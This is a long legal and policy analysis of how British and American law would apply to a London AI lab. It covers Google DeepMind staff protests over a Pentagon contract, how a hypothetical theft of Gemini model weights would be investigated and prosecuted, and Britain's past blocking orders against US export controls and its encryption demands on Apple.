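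British export controls would probably not give ministers a say either, even if the weights came from Britain, because the control on military use does not cover the United States.

### Objections and resignations

Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* that about 600 Google employees opposed the company's Pentagon contract. One of them was Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who resigned after spending months urging Google to adopt stronger restrictions. He said the deal lacked safeguards against killer robots and mass surveillance by AI. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes taking his case to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and writes that senior managers had insisted the company would not give in to the Pentagon.

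Sofia Liguori, an Italian research engineer, is the most visible example of the dispute reaching the London office. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she joined the company in 2023 to work on AI that would route electricity more efficiently. She became uneasy when she learned about Project Nimbus, through which Google supplies computing and AI tools to Israel. The day after Google announced the Pentagon agreement, she stopped work, using sick leave and holiday.

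Liguori left in October. In a letter to colleagues, she urged them to "stay human" and wrote that she no longer believed their technology would have a net positive effect on society. Her objection went beyond the wording of the contract, so tighter limits on autonomous weapons might not have kept her at the company.

Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher who resigned the same month, told the BBC that Google "seems to have no right to control or veto" the Pentagon's use of its AI, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). He also thought the company had little ability to see how the military was using it. If he is right, the disagreement over whether the contract contains safeguards matters less than it seems to, because Google could not enforce them.

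A Google spokesperson told the BBC that the company follows a consistent process for reviewing public-sector contracts and checks that they comply with its acceptable use policies and AI principles. Google also said that employees have dedicated channels for raising concerns and that it forbids retaliation. The reply does not address Kirsch's point about what Google can see or stop once the military has the model.

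The number of people who have left is unclear, as the BBC spoke to several who had resigned or were about to but gave no total. One anonymous employee expected many motivated colleagues to leave and younger researchers to replace them, calling it a possible "changing of the guard". In that case, the resignations would change the London office's staff more than Google's policy.

### The union campaign

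London staff had begun to organise before the Pentagon agreement. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Two months later the Financial Times reported that about 300 Google DeepMind employees in London were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because of the company's military work. In May 2026 the union announced upcoming talks about recognition. Recognition would require the employer to negotiate with the union.

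Even if the union wins recognition, its legal rights will be narrow. If an employer refuses to recognise a union that has enough support, a public body called the Central Arbitration Committee can order it to do so. The order covers bargaining over pay, hours and holidays. It does not give staff a vote on which customers the company accepts, although an employer can agree to discuss other subjects.

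The law on strikes imposes a similar limit. A union is protected from lawsuits only if its strike is mainly about matters such as employment terms or how the employer allocates work. A strike to make Google cancel the Pentagon agreement might be too political to qualify. A strike for the right to refuse military projects would be more likely to qualify, because it concerns the employees' own duties. The Google company that employs them in Britain could grant that right without any change to the Pentagon contract.

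Liguori told the BBC that her contract barred her for life from criticising Google, and that colleagues feared retaliation. British law overrides any contract term that stops a worker from making a protected disclosure, such as properly reporting a crime or a danger to people's health. Disclosures to the press must meet stricter conditions, and a moral objection to a lawful contract would probably not be protected.

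California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, but someone employed in London probably could not rely on it. A London researcher who believed that Google was guarding its model weights badly would be safer reporting this inside the company, or to a British regulator if it fell within that regulator's remit.

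## Who would investigate and prosecute a theft of model weights from a London office

Stealing an unreleased AI model for a foreign state is a serious crime in both Britain and the United States, and one theft from a London office could break both countries' laws. British police would make the arrest, because the FBI has no powers in London. Much of the evidence would be in the United States, and prosecutors from the two countries would have to agree where to hold the trial.

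Suppose a British researcher at Google DeepMind in King's Cross copies the weights of an unreleased Gemini model from a server in Iowa to a portable drive. She gives the drive to a foreign state's intelligence officer, who recruited her in London.

### Discovery at Google

Google's security team would act first. It needs no legal power to do so because Google owns the systems. It could cancel the researcher's permissions, preserve the access logs and take back her work laptop.

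A theft might not be discovered for a long time. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer later convicted in California, took 1,255 internal documents, about 14,000 pages, between the spring of 2022 and the spring of 2023. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* describes how he copied text into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Those files were tiny compared with a large model's weights, so a copy of the weights should be easier to spot if someone is monitoring transfers.

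Google would then decide whom to tell. British law does not generally require victims to report crimes. Google LLC probably owns the weights, so its lawyers might well call the FBI first, and FBI staff at the US embassy in London would pass the case to British authorities. The National Cyber Security Centre could help Google work out how the file left and whether anyone else had access, but it does not run criminal investigations.

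### MI5, the police and the FBI

MI5 investigates spying but cannot arrest anyone. If the researcher did not know that Google had noticed, MI5 might prefer to watch her for a while and identify the officer she was meeting. MI5 would need a warrant from the Home Secretary, approved by a senior judge, to intercept her messages.

Counter Terrorism Policing, a national network of specialist police units that also handles espionage, would make the arrest. Under the *National Security Act 2023*, officers can arrest without a warrant anyone they reasonably suspect of involvement in "foreign power threat activity". This includes preparing to steal a trade secret for a foreign state, so police can arrest a suspect before the weights are handed over. They can hold the suspect for 48 hours, and a court can extend this to 14 days. The Act also lets them search the suspect's home and monitor their bank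 accounts, with a court's approval in most cases.

The intelligence officer might escape arrest. If he were an accredited diplomat, he would have immunity, and Britain could only expel him.

The FBI would investigate the American side. Its agents could examine the Iowa server with Google's consent and interview staff in California, but they could interview a witness in London only if both the British authorities and the witness agreed. The FBI investigated Ding, and a Justice Department section that specialises in counterintelligence and export control prosecuted him, according to CyberInsider's *Former Google engineer convicted for leaking AI tech secrets to China* (2026).

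The Crown Prosecution Service would decide on British charges. A prosecution for any of the three main offences also needs the consent of the Attorney General, the government's chief legal adviser.

### The offences in both countries

The British offences come from the National Security Act, and the American ones from the Economic Espionage Act of 1996.

| Offence | What prosecutors must prove | Conduct abroad | Maximum prison sentence |
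|---|---|---|---|
| UK: obtaining or disclosing protected information | The person took or disclosed information restricted to protect the UK, for a purpose she knew or should have known would harm the UK's safety or interests, and met the foreign power condition | Covered, whoever does it | Life |
| UK: obtaining or disclosing trade secrets | The person took, kept or disclosed a trade secret, knew or should have known that she had no permission, and met the foreign power condition | Covered, but if everything happened abroad, only when a UK person holds the secret | 14 years |
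| UK: assisting a foreign intelligence service | The person meant to give material help to a service's UK-related activities, or knew or should have known that her conduct was likely to | Covered, but if everything happened abroad, only for UK persons and people working for the Crown | 14 years |
| US: economic espionage | The person knowingly took, sent or received a trade secret, intending or knowing that this would benefit a foreign government or a body or agent acting for one | Covered if the offender is American or an act furthering the crime took place in the US | 15 years |
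| US: theft of trade secrets | The person took a commercial trade secret for someone else's economic benefit, intending or knowing that this would injure its owner | Same as for economic espionage | 10 years |

Two of the British offences depend on the *foreign power condition*. A person meets it if she acts for or on behalf of a foreign power and knows, or reasonably ought to know, that she is doing so. This includes acting on a state's instructions, with its money or in collaboration with it, even indirectly through one or more companies. She also meets it if she intends her conduct to benefit a foreign power, even if she has not decided which one.

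The trade secrets offence fits the researcher best. Unreleased weights are secret and valuable, she had no permission to take them, and she knew who was receiving them. The government's *Explanatory Notes* to the Act give a very similar example, in which an employee discloses a secret about sensitive AI technology to someone working for a foreign power, and both commit the offence. Prosecutors do not have to show any harm to Britain.

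Assisting a foreign intelligence service is also a strong charge, because the officer recruited her in London and activities in the UK count as "UK-related". The charge would be weaker if she had sent the file directly to a foreign university that worked for its government.

The protected information offence carries a life sentence but would be harder to prove. Google restricts access to Gemini's weights mainly to protect its business and prevent misuse, whereas the Act covers information restricted to protect the safety or interests of the UK. The Act also covers information that one would reasonably expect to be restricted for that purpose, and prosecutors could rely on this instead. Their argument would be stronger for a model that was very good at attacking British computer networks than for one that was only better at routine tasks such as writing emails.

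If the researcher had done everything on a trip to California, the British trade secrets offence would apply only if a UK person possessed or controlled the weights. Google LLC is not a UK person, but anyone who lives in the UK is, so prosecutors could argue that her colleagues in London also controlled the weights.

American law would probably cover the original theft, although the researcher is British and never left London. She made a server in Iowa read the file and send it to her, which prosecutors would call an act in the United States that furthered the crime, as the law requires. American courts have interpreted this requirement broadly. In *Motorola v. Hytera* (2024), a civil case, a federal appeals court held that a Chinese company had met it by promoting products containing stolen technology at American trade shows.

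### What prosecutors had to prove against Linwei Ding

Ding's case shows how hard it can be to prove that a thief meant to help a foreign government. He is a Chinese citizen who joined Google in 2019. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), prosecutors said he began taking files three years later, while a Chinese technology startup was trying to recruit him. The files described the hardware and software Google uses to train large models.

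Prosecutors divided the material into seven categories of trade secret and charged Ding with one count of theft and one count of economic espionage for each category. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on all 14 counts after three hours of deliberation, as Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports.

The judge, Vince Chhabria, had ruled earlier that prosecutors did not need to show a foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft, according to Courthouse News. They did need to show that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. At a hearing in June, Chhabria doubted that they had shown this. Ding had finished uploading the files by April 2023, but the evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies dated from September and October of that year.

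Prosecutors replied that Ding had planned as early as May 2022 to build up his own company, Zhisuan, in partnership with the Chinese government. They also pointed out that he had downloaded the files to his personal laptop in December 2023. Chhabria answered that prosecutors had not presented the download to the jury as a theft.

On 20 August he acquitted Ding of economic espionage and upheld the seven theft convictions. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. At most, Ding had formed an intent in late 2023 to "make money off the Chinese government".

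Ding faced up to 10 years in prison on each theft count. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervision, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, as Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. The Justice Department is appealing the acquittals, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction.

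The case against the London researcher would be easier because she handed the drive to an intelligence officer. If police had instead stopped her at Heathrow with the drive and no sign of a buyer, prosecutors would have faced the same problem as in Ding's case. They could partly avoid the dispute over timing, since both countries' laws also cover keeping a stolen trade secret, and a suspect's plans may become clearer after the theft. But they would still need evidence that she was connected to a foreign state or intended to benefit one.

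A British prosecutor who failed to prove that connection would also have fewer other charges available, because Britain has no general crime of stealing a trade secret. The jury's theft verdicts against Ding survived because the American offence of trade secret theft does not require proof of a link to a foreign state.

### How evidence crosses the Atlantic

The most important evidence would probably be Google's logs showing which account copied the weights and when. Google could give them to the police voluntarily. For a trial, British prosecutors would probably also make a formal request under the UK-US mutual legal assistance treaty, so that American officials could obtain records and witness statements in a form the court would accept. These requests often take months.

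The UK–US Data Access Agreement, signed in 2019 and brought into force in 2022, is a faster way to get a suspect's private messages. It lets authorities in one country send an order for users' data directly to a company in the other. The crime must be serious, and the trade secrets offence clearly is. British police would ask a judge for an overseas production order. They would then send it through a Home Office unit, as The Record's *United Kingdom given right to directly request data from American companies* explains.

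If the researcher had used a personal Gmail account to arrange the handover, the police could order Google, the victim of the theft, to produce her emails.

Britain may not use the Agreement to get the data of US citizens, US permanent residents or anyone in the United States, and the US may not use it to get the data of anyone in the UK, according to Inside Privacy. If the researcher were an American citizen living in London, British police would have to use the slower treaty process to get her Gmail.

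The Agreement probably does not cover her work account either. The text Statewatch published as *USA UK Cloud agreement* excludes accounts that someone on the receiving country's side also uses or controls, and Google LLC controls its employees' accounts.

The FBI could read her Gmail without using the Agreement, because an American judge could issue a warrant to Google. *Unpacking and Updating the CLOUD Act* (Daskal, 2026) explains that American investigators can compel providers covered by US law to produce data wherever it is stored. If she had used a British email company, the FBI would have to ask the British authorities for help.

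So far Britain has used the Agreement mostly for intelligence. Lawfare reports that Britain had made 20,142 requests by October 2024, of which only 37 were production orders for stored data. Most of the others were for wiretaps. British prosecutors generally cannot use intercepted communications as evidence in a criminal trial, although they can use stored emails obtained through a production order. A wiretap might lead the police to the handover, but they would need other evidence of it, such as surveillance photographs or the drive.

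### Where the trial would take place

To try the researcher in America, the US government would have to request her extradition. It would need to provide only enough information to justify an arrest, not its whole case. A judge in London would check that her conduct was a crime in both countries, punishable by at least a year in prison. The British trade secrets offence is close enough to the American one that this test should not be difficult to meet. If the judge allowed the request, the Home Secretary would make the final decision and could refuse extradition only on limited grounds. Appeals can add years to the process.

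The suspect's best argument against extradition would be the *forum bar*, which Parliament introduced in 2013. A judge must refuse extradition if a substantial part of the suspect's activity took place in the UK and a trial abroad would not be in the interests of justice. The judge considers where most of the harm occurred, where the evidence is and how closely the suspect is connected to Britain.

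It is hard to predict when the forum bar will prevent an extradition. In 2018 the High Court relied on it in refusing to extradite Lauri Love, a British man accused of hacking American government computers. The court also found that his poor health would make extradition oppressive. Mike Lynch, a British software entrepreneur accused of fraud, made the same argument and lost because much of the alleged harm was in the United States. Britain extradited him in 2023, and an American jury acquitted him the following year.

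A British prosecutor can prevent the researcher from relying on the forum bar by certifying that she should not face trial in the UK. Permitted reasons include a lack of admissible evidence and the risk of exposing sensitive material. Either could arise in a case built on MI5's work, but a British court can exclude the public from most of a National Security Act trial, which reduces the risk of exposure.

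Britain would probably try her first, because she lived and acted there, the officer recruited her there, and the police would already have her in custody. The two countries' chief law officers agreed guidance in 2007 under which prosecutors should discuss such cases early and decide where each should proceed. Once a British court had convicted or acquitted her, the rule against double jeopardy would prevent her extradition for the same offence.

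None of this would help much if she had fled to the state that recruited her, which would be unlikely to send her back. Prosecuting the recipient is difficult too. The Justice Department spent about 15 years on a case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned steel group accused of obtaining trade secrets stolen from the chemical company DuPont, and then dropped it. The group's companies had contested for years whether prosecutors had properly served them with a summons, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*.

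Sanctions are an alternative that needs no trial. ABC News reports that in October 2026 the US State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up programme that had invested in it, and three related companies.

### The same theft with one fact changed

The table shows how one change to the original case would affect the likely charges.

| Change | Charges in Britain | Charges in the United States |
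|---|---|---|
| The server is at Waltham Cross | No change | Economic espionage only if there is another link to the US |
| The buyer is a private company with no link to a state | Computer misuse or fraud | Theft of trade secrets |
| The recipient is an allied government, such as France | Trade secrets, and perhaps assisting an intelligence service | Economic espionage |

If the researcher had copied the file from a British server, prosecutors in Washington would need to find some other act in the United States. They might have one if a system in California had approved her login, or if she had stored the weights in an American cloud account. If she were an American citizen, they would need no such act. They could get her Gmail from Google in any case, but that evidence would not by itself give them authority to prosecute the theft. Copying from a British server would also give her a stronger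 argument against extradition.

The British case would change most if the buyer were a private company. The National Security Act offences would not apply unless police found that a state was behind the company, so MI5 would probably leave the case to a police cybercrime unit or the National Crime Agency. The researcher would not be guilty of theft in English law. In *Oxford v Moss*, a 1970s case about a student who took an exam paper in advance, the court held that confidential information is not property that can be stolen.

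Prosecutors would have to use more general offences. Unauthorised access to a computer carries up to two years in prison and can cover an employee who copies data without permission, even if her password works. Fraud by abuse of position carries up to 10 years, but prosecutors would have to show that her job required her to protect Google's financial interests. Google could also sue her and ask the High Court to order the buyer not to use the weights.

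In the US, the theft charge would carry up to 10 years in prison, regardless of who bought the weights. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who took files from Google's self-driving car project, was sentenced to 18 months in a case that involved no foreign state, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. His sentence was longer than Ding's, though President Trump later pardoned Levandowski.

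Neither country exempts its allies from its law against stealing trade secrets for a foreign government. The British Act defines a foreign power to include any foreign government, so a researcher who secretly gave Gemini's weights to an American intelligence agency could be guilty of the trade secrets offence. The Attorney General could refuse consent to a prosecution, and would have strong political reasons to do so. American law treats Britain's government as foreign, so a researcher who secretly gave an unreleased model to Britain's AI Security Institute because she thought it needed testing could face an economic espionage charge in the United States. She could not be charged with the British trade secrets offence unless a foreign power was also involved.

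Permission from the owner would change the answer in both examples. If Google LLC had agreed to share the model, the researcher would only have been doing her job.

### Punishing a theft and preventing one

All these offences apply to the people who take or receive the weights. A lab does not commit any of them by guarding the weights badly. The National Security Act makes company officers liable for neglect only when their neglect leads the company itself to commit an offence, and a company whose model is stolen by a spy is the victim of the offence.

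The US Economic Espionage Act gives developers some reason to guard their weights, because it treats information as a trade secret only if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. If a lab let every employee copy its weights, prosecutors might be unable to charge a thief under the Act. The British definition of a trade secret covers information that a company would be expected to protect, whether or not it did. This makes a conviction easier, but it gives a company such as Google less reason to be careful, because the criminal law would still protect its weights if it left them unguarded.

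The threat of prison may deter a researcher with a home and family in London, but it is less likely to deter the foreign intelligence officer who recruits her and then flies home. His government could also be running the stolen model long before any trial.

A preventive duty would apply before anyone committed a crime. It might require a second person to approve every copy of the weights, and an inspector could check whether the lab complied. Google may choose such controls itself, but British police investigating the theft could not require them. The police could show Google how the researcher got the file out, but Google would decide whether to fix the weakness.

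## When London and Washington gave opposite orders: the 1982 pipeline and Apple's encryption

In 1982 Britain forbade a Scottish engineering company to obey an American export ban. The company sent its turbines to the Soviet Union, and the United States punished it. In 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple, an American company, to provide access to encrypted data, and American officials pressed Britain to back down.

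If a US order cut a London AI lab off from its own model, Britain could probably use the powers it used in 1982. They might keep work going on machines that a British company runs in Britain, but they would not restore access to a server in Iowa that Google controls from California.

### The American ban on pipeline equipment

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was building a pipeline about 3,500 miles long to carry natural gas from Siberia to Western Europe. European companies had contracts to supply turbines for it and depended on rotors that the American company General Electric (GE) made or licensed. After Poland's government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan blamed the Soviet Union and stopped exports of American oil and gas equipment to it, as Perlow (1983) recounts in *Taking Peacetime Trade Sanctions to the Limit*.

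GE had already delivered some rotors to John Brown Engineering in Clydebank, near Glasgow, and to an Italian company, Nuovo Pignone. A French company had a licence to make more. On 18 June 1982 Reagan closed this gap by extending the controls to companies outside the United States. They now needed American permission to send the Soviet Union:

- oil and gas equipment of American origin, even if it had already left the United States
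- such equipment from any country, if Americans owned or controlled the seller
- such equipment made with American technical data, if the maker held a licence from an American company or paid it royalties

The last rule applied regardless of when the data had left the United States, so it disrupted contracts that companies had signed long before. John Brown, which had a turbine contract worth $104 million, had no American owner. Its only connection with the United States was a technology agreement with GE, according to *Licensing Impact of Foreign Policy Motivated Retroactive Reexport Regulations* (Brunsvold and Bagarazzi, 1983).

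The US government could point to promises by foreign companies. The Congressional Research Service (1982) explained that since the early 1950s, foreign buyers of American technology had been required to agree in their contracts to follow US rules when reselling it or products made with it.

The European Community, the forerunner of the EU, rejected this argument in its *Comments on the U.S. Regulations* (1982). It said that a private contract cannot give a state authority it lacks under international law, and that "goods and technology do not have any nationality". It also accused the United States of inconsistency, because American law forbade American companies to help other countries enforce their boycotts.

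Perlow agreed that the June rules broke international law as they applied to European companies, but thought an American court might still uphold them. When the American parent of one French company sued, the US government argued that an export of technology continued for as long as a foreign company had a licence to use it. Perlow answered that an export is an event that happens when someone sends or reveals the information. The 2026 dispute over Anthropic's models raised a similar question about whether a person who uses a model receives an export at all.

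### Britain's orders under the 1980 Act

Britain's blocking statute, the *Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980*, lets the government forbid companies on British territory to obey another state's orders. According to Voetelink's *Limits on the Extraterritoriality of United States Export Control and Sanctions Legislation* (2022), Parliament passed it mainly because of American competition law. American courts can award claimants in competition cases three times their losses, and the Act lets British companies sue to recover what they paid beyond those losses.

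Section 1 of the Act deals with foreign trade controls and gives the Secretary of State three powers:

1. To declare by order that a foreign measure threatens British trading interests. The order can cover the measure only as it applies to things done outside the foreign country by people or companies doing business in the UK.
2. To make businesses in the UK report any demand that they receive under the measure, or any threat of one.
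3. To direct businesses in the UK not to comply.

Lord Cockfield, the trade secretary, made the declaration on 30 June 1982. In a Commons answer that Hansard, Parliament's official record, dates to 19 July, a junior minister called the declaration "an essential legal preliminary" to further action. The declaration did not release any company from a contract.

Cockfield hoped to negotiate a solution, but on 2 August he told the House of Lords that the Americans had not responded. That day he directed four British companies not to comply with the embargo: John Brown Engineering, Smith International (North Sea), Baker Oil Tools (United Kingdom) and AAF. All four had signed their contracts before the embargo. In the debate, an opposition peer said that about 3,000 jobs depended on the work, and another put unemployment in Clydebank at nearly 20 per cent (Hansard, 1982).

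Cockfield limited his directions to four companies because he did not want to escalate the dispute. Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, had taken the same position in a message to Reagan on 30 July. Earlier that month, Reagan had written to her that his information about the consequences for John Brown "differs from yours", according to a list of declassified files in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Soviet Union* (2012).

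The British directions forbade the companies to obey the American ban, but did not order them to deliver anything. France went further with Dresser France, a subsidiary of Dresser Industries of Dallas. On 23 August the French government issued a requisition order requiring the company to finish and deliver its compressors.

### Shipments, penalties and a settlement

Dresser France had the earliest delivery date. On 26 August French police watched over the loading of its compressors onto a ship bound for the Soviet Union. That afternoon the US Commerce Department issued a temporary denial order, which barred the company from any transaction involving American goods or technical data. The department also punished Creusot-Loire, a French company it accused of helping with the sale, according to a New Zealand newspaper report archived in Papers Past.

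An order that broad could have ruined John Brown, which was already in financial trouble. In another report in Papers Past, an unnamed American official gave this as a reason for a lighter penalty and added that "the British are good allies". Papers Past also records that the US Treasury secretary then said the sanctions had been too sweeping and would cover only oil and gas equipment and technology.

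On 9 September a Soviet freighter left Glasgow carrying six John Brown turbines with rotors and blades from GE, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *British ignore US policy, send turbines to USSR*. The Commerce Department issued a denial order against John Brown the same day. In October it imposed export bans on four West German companies after one of them shipped turbines from Bremerhaven, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US places export bans on 4 German companies*.

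The US commerce secretary estimated that these penalties would cost John Brown and three other European companies between $75 million and $600 million each in sales over three years. American companies would lose about $600 million.

Britain had ordered John Brown to defy the ban but took no responsibility for the consequences. In October a minister told MPs that the effect of the American measures was "primarily a matter for the firms concerned", according to Hansard's *Siberian Pipeline Project* (1982).

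Several companies sued or began administrative cases in the United States, but diplomats settled the dispute first. On 13 November Reagan lifted the sanctions and announced that the allies had substantially agreed to restrict credit to the Soviet Union and to sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied alternatives. Three hours later the French foreign ministry said that France was not a party to the agreement. According to Hansard, Thatcher welcomed the end of the "heavy penalties" on British companies, John Brown in particular.

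The British directions got the turbines shipped. Their role in ending the sanctions is harder to judge, because France, Italy and West Germany were also resisting and American companies were losing business. John Brown could defy the ban only because the turbines were already in Scotland. If GE had still held the rotors, the British government could not have obtained them by issuing an order.

### The Dutch court's answer in the Sensor case

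Only one court is known to have ruled on whether the June 1982 rules bound a European company. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch subsidiary of an American corporation, had agreed to sell a French company 2,400 strings of geophones, instruments that detect vibrations in the ground. The delivery terms mentioned the Soviet Union. Sensor later refused to deliver, saying that a subsidiary of an American company had to respect the embargo, according to Quimbee's summary for law students, *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V*. The buyer sued in The Hague.

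In *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1982), decided on 17 September, the court considered three grounds on which American law might apply:

- **Nationality.** A state may regulate its own companies abroad. Sensor was a Dutch company under Dutch law, and American ownership did not change that.
- **Protection of the state.** A state may act against foreign conduct that threatens its security. The embargo served American foreign policy, which was not enough.
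- **Effects.** Some courts let a state regulate foreign conduct that has direct, foreseeable and substantial effects on its territory. The court could not see how a sale of non-American goods by a non-American exporter would have such effects in the United States.

Sensor also argued that the embargo was outside its control and so excused it from performing the contract. The court rejected this defence and ordered Sensor to deliver. The court did not need a blocking statute, because it could enforce the buyer's contract.

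The reasoning is persuasive, and later scholars have reached similar conclusions. Nagel (2023), in *Unilateral Extraterritorial Sanctions*, argues that neither a company's American owner nor the American origin of its goods gives the United States authority over it. But a Dutch trial court's judgment does not bind British courts or American officials. The case also concerned goods with no American origin, whereas a London researcher may need model weights stored on a server in Iowa. The United States can claim ordinary territorial jurisdiction over that server, so *Sensor* would not help her get access to the weights.

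### What Britain can demand from Apple

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 governs surveillance by British police and intelligence agencies. It allows the Home Secretary to send a *technical capability notice* to a company that provides communications services in the UK, including online storage. The notice requires the company to keep the technical means of helping with surveillance, and can also require it to remove encryption that it applied itself. Officials still need a separate warrant or authorisation to obtain anyone's data.

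Before issuing a notice, the Home Secretary must consult the company and consider the cost and whether the change is technically possible. The notice must be necessary and proportionate, and a senior judge must approve it. The Act lets the Home Secretary send notices to companies abroad and require them to act outside the UK. A court can enforce a notice with an injunction, but against a company outside the UK it can do so only for some kinds of surveillance. The company needs the Home Secretary's permission to reveal that the notice exists.

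A company can ask the Home Secretary to review a notice, and the Home Secretary then takes advice from a technical board and a judge. A 2024 amendment bars the company from making changes during the review that would reduce its ability to help the authorities.

Britain sent Apple a notice in January 2025, and the Washington Post revealed it the next month. The notice reportedly concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts iCloud backups, photos and other files with keys held only on the user's own devices. Apple cannot read those files, so it cannot give them to the police. The Post reported that Britain wanted access to such files for users anywhere in the world.

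Apple could have obeyed only by redesigning Advanced Data Protection. On 21 February it instead stopped offering the feature to new users in Britain and said existing British users would eventually have to turn it off. Apple holds the keys to most ordinary iCloud data, so the change gave British investigators a way to obtain British users' files with a warrant. The change did not meet the reported demand for access to the data of users in other countries.

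Apple also challenged the notice at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Office asked the tribunal to keep even the basic facts of the case secret. In April 2025 the tribunal refused and confirmed that Apple had brought a claim about a technical capability notice.

### American pressure and the second notice

Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, wrote to members of Congress in February 2025 that a demand for access to Americans' encrypted data would be an egregious violation of their privacy. She asked government lawyers whether such a demand would breach the UK–US Data Access Agreement, which bars Britain from targeting Americans' data. President Trump compared the British demand to something one might hear about in China.

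The agreement gave the United States leverage because British investigators rely on it heavily and either government can end it. It was less useful as a legal argument because, under the American law behind it, such agreements may neither require companies to be able to decrypt data nor prevent them from decrypting it. Encryption therefore falls outside the agreement.

No American authority is known to have ordered Apple to disobey Britain. The closest any came was in August 2025, when the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, wrote to Apple, Google's parent and other technology companies. He warned that weakening Americans' encryption to satisfy a foreign government might break the US law against unfair or deceptive business practices. Apple could therefore have faced an American penalty for obeying Britain, as John Brown did in 1982.

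A few days before that letter, Gabbard had announced that Britain would drop its demand for access to Americans' data. In October the Financial Times reported that Britain had sent Apple a second notice in September, this time covering only British users. American pressure had apparently narrowed the demand without ending it. Apple said it still could not offer Advanced Data Protection to new users in Britain.

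The secrecy rules leave the position at the end of 2026 uncertain. The public can see which features Apple offers in Britain, but Apple cannot freely say whether the second notice still applies or what it requires.

The Home Secretary could send Google a similar notice about conversations with Gemini, if the chatbot counts as a communications service. The notice might require Google to remain able to hand over a suspect's chats. It would be a poor way to make Google guard its model weights or let AISI test a new model, because these notices are meant to make surveillance possible.

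### If a US order cut off a London lab

Suppose BIS sends Google LLC a letter like the one Anthropic received in June 2026. The letter concerns an unreleased Gemini model and has no exemption for London staff.

British ministers could probably use the 1980 Act against a US export-control letter to an American-owned lab in London. The Act remains in force, and in 1982 Cockfield applied it to the same American rules, the Export Administration Regulations. It covers measures taken "by or under" foreign law, which should include a letter to one company. Research for a parent company is a business activity, so it counts as trade under the Act.

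British courts would be unlikely to question ministers' judgment about the damage to trade. The government issued *The Protection of Trading Interests (US Antitrust Measures) Order 1983* during an American lawsuit over the collapse of Laker Airways, a British airline. The House of Lords, sitting as a court, upheld the order and the accompanying directions.

Britain also has a newer blocking law, inherited from the EU. The UK Government (1996) made breaching it an offence and provided that the main powers of the 1980 Act do not apply where it does. The newer law covers only listed American laws, mainly on Cuba and Iran. The Export Administration Regulations are not listed, so ministers would have to use the 1980 Act.

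They could direct Google UK Limited and DeepMind Technologies Limited not to comply with the American letter. The companies' London managers could not then delete a copy of the model that they held, or order British staff to stop using it. A court could fine the companies if they knowingly disobeyed.

The direction would have much less effect on Google LLC. Section 1 does not apply to things done in the United States, such as removing a London researcher's permissions on an Iowa server. Under section 3, a foreign company commits no offence if it disobeys a direction by acting outside the UK. Google LLC, acting from California, could therefore shut out the London office without breaking the Act, even if the server were in Britain.

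The effect of a British direction would depend on where the model was and who controlled access to it:

| Where the model is | Who controls access | Would the direction keep it open to London staff? |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa | Google LLC, from California | No |
| Waltham Cross | Google LLC, from California | No, because Google LLC can remove permissions remotely |
| Waltham Cross | A British company, from Britain | Probably, while the machines keep working without help from Google LLC |
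| A separate computer in London | A British company | Yes, but staff would have only that version |

Google appears to manage access centrally, so the first two rows are the realistic ones. The last two resemble John Brown's position, because the valuable object is already in Britain and controlled by a British company. They would apply only if Google had set up its systems differently before the dispute began.

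The French approach would not help much more. Britain has no ordinary power to make a company supply a model to its own researchers. In a serious emergency, ministers can make temporary regulations that allow them to requisition property. That might include a computer in London holding the weights, but it could not include a server in Iowa.

A British customer might be more likely to succeed with a contract claim like the one against Sensor. If a British company had promised a hospital a model that ran on British machines, an English court could order it to honour the contract or pay damages, and a direction under the 1980 Act would strengthen the hospital's case. But English courts generally do not enforce a promise to do something illegal in the place where it must be done, so a contract for access to a model running in Iowa would probably fail.

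### Should Britain use the Act?

The best argument for using the Act is that it would turn a private company's problem into a dispute between governments. When BIS restricted Anthropic's models, the company had to negotiate alone with officials who could prosecute it. A British declaration would publicly commit ministers to supporting the London lab. They could issue one within days, without a new law, and it would give Google a reason to ask BIS for an exemption. *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law* (Voetelink, 2023) argues that the United States should better justify its claims over foreign companies if it wants other states to accept them. A formal objection from a close ally would add to the pressure on the United States to do so.

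A direction might also protect the British companies in an American court, because American judges sometimes excuse a company for conduct that a foreign government compelled on its own territory. They have mostly done so in competition cases, though, and Google could not count on the same treatment under export law.

The first argument against is that the American penalties are harsher. A company that ignores a British direction faces a fine, but no one can go to prison for it. Google's American executives could go to prison for wilfully breaking American export law, so they would probably obey the American government over the British one.

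Companies often give in to American pressure before any penalty is imposed. Voetelink describes how Allseas, a Dutch-Swiss company laying the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline, stopped work almost overnight because of the threat of US sanctions.

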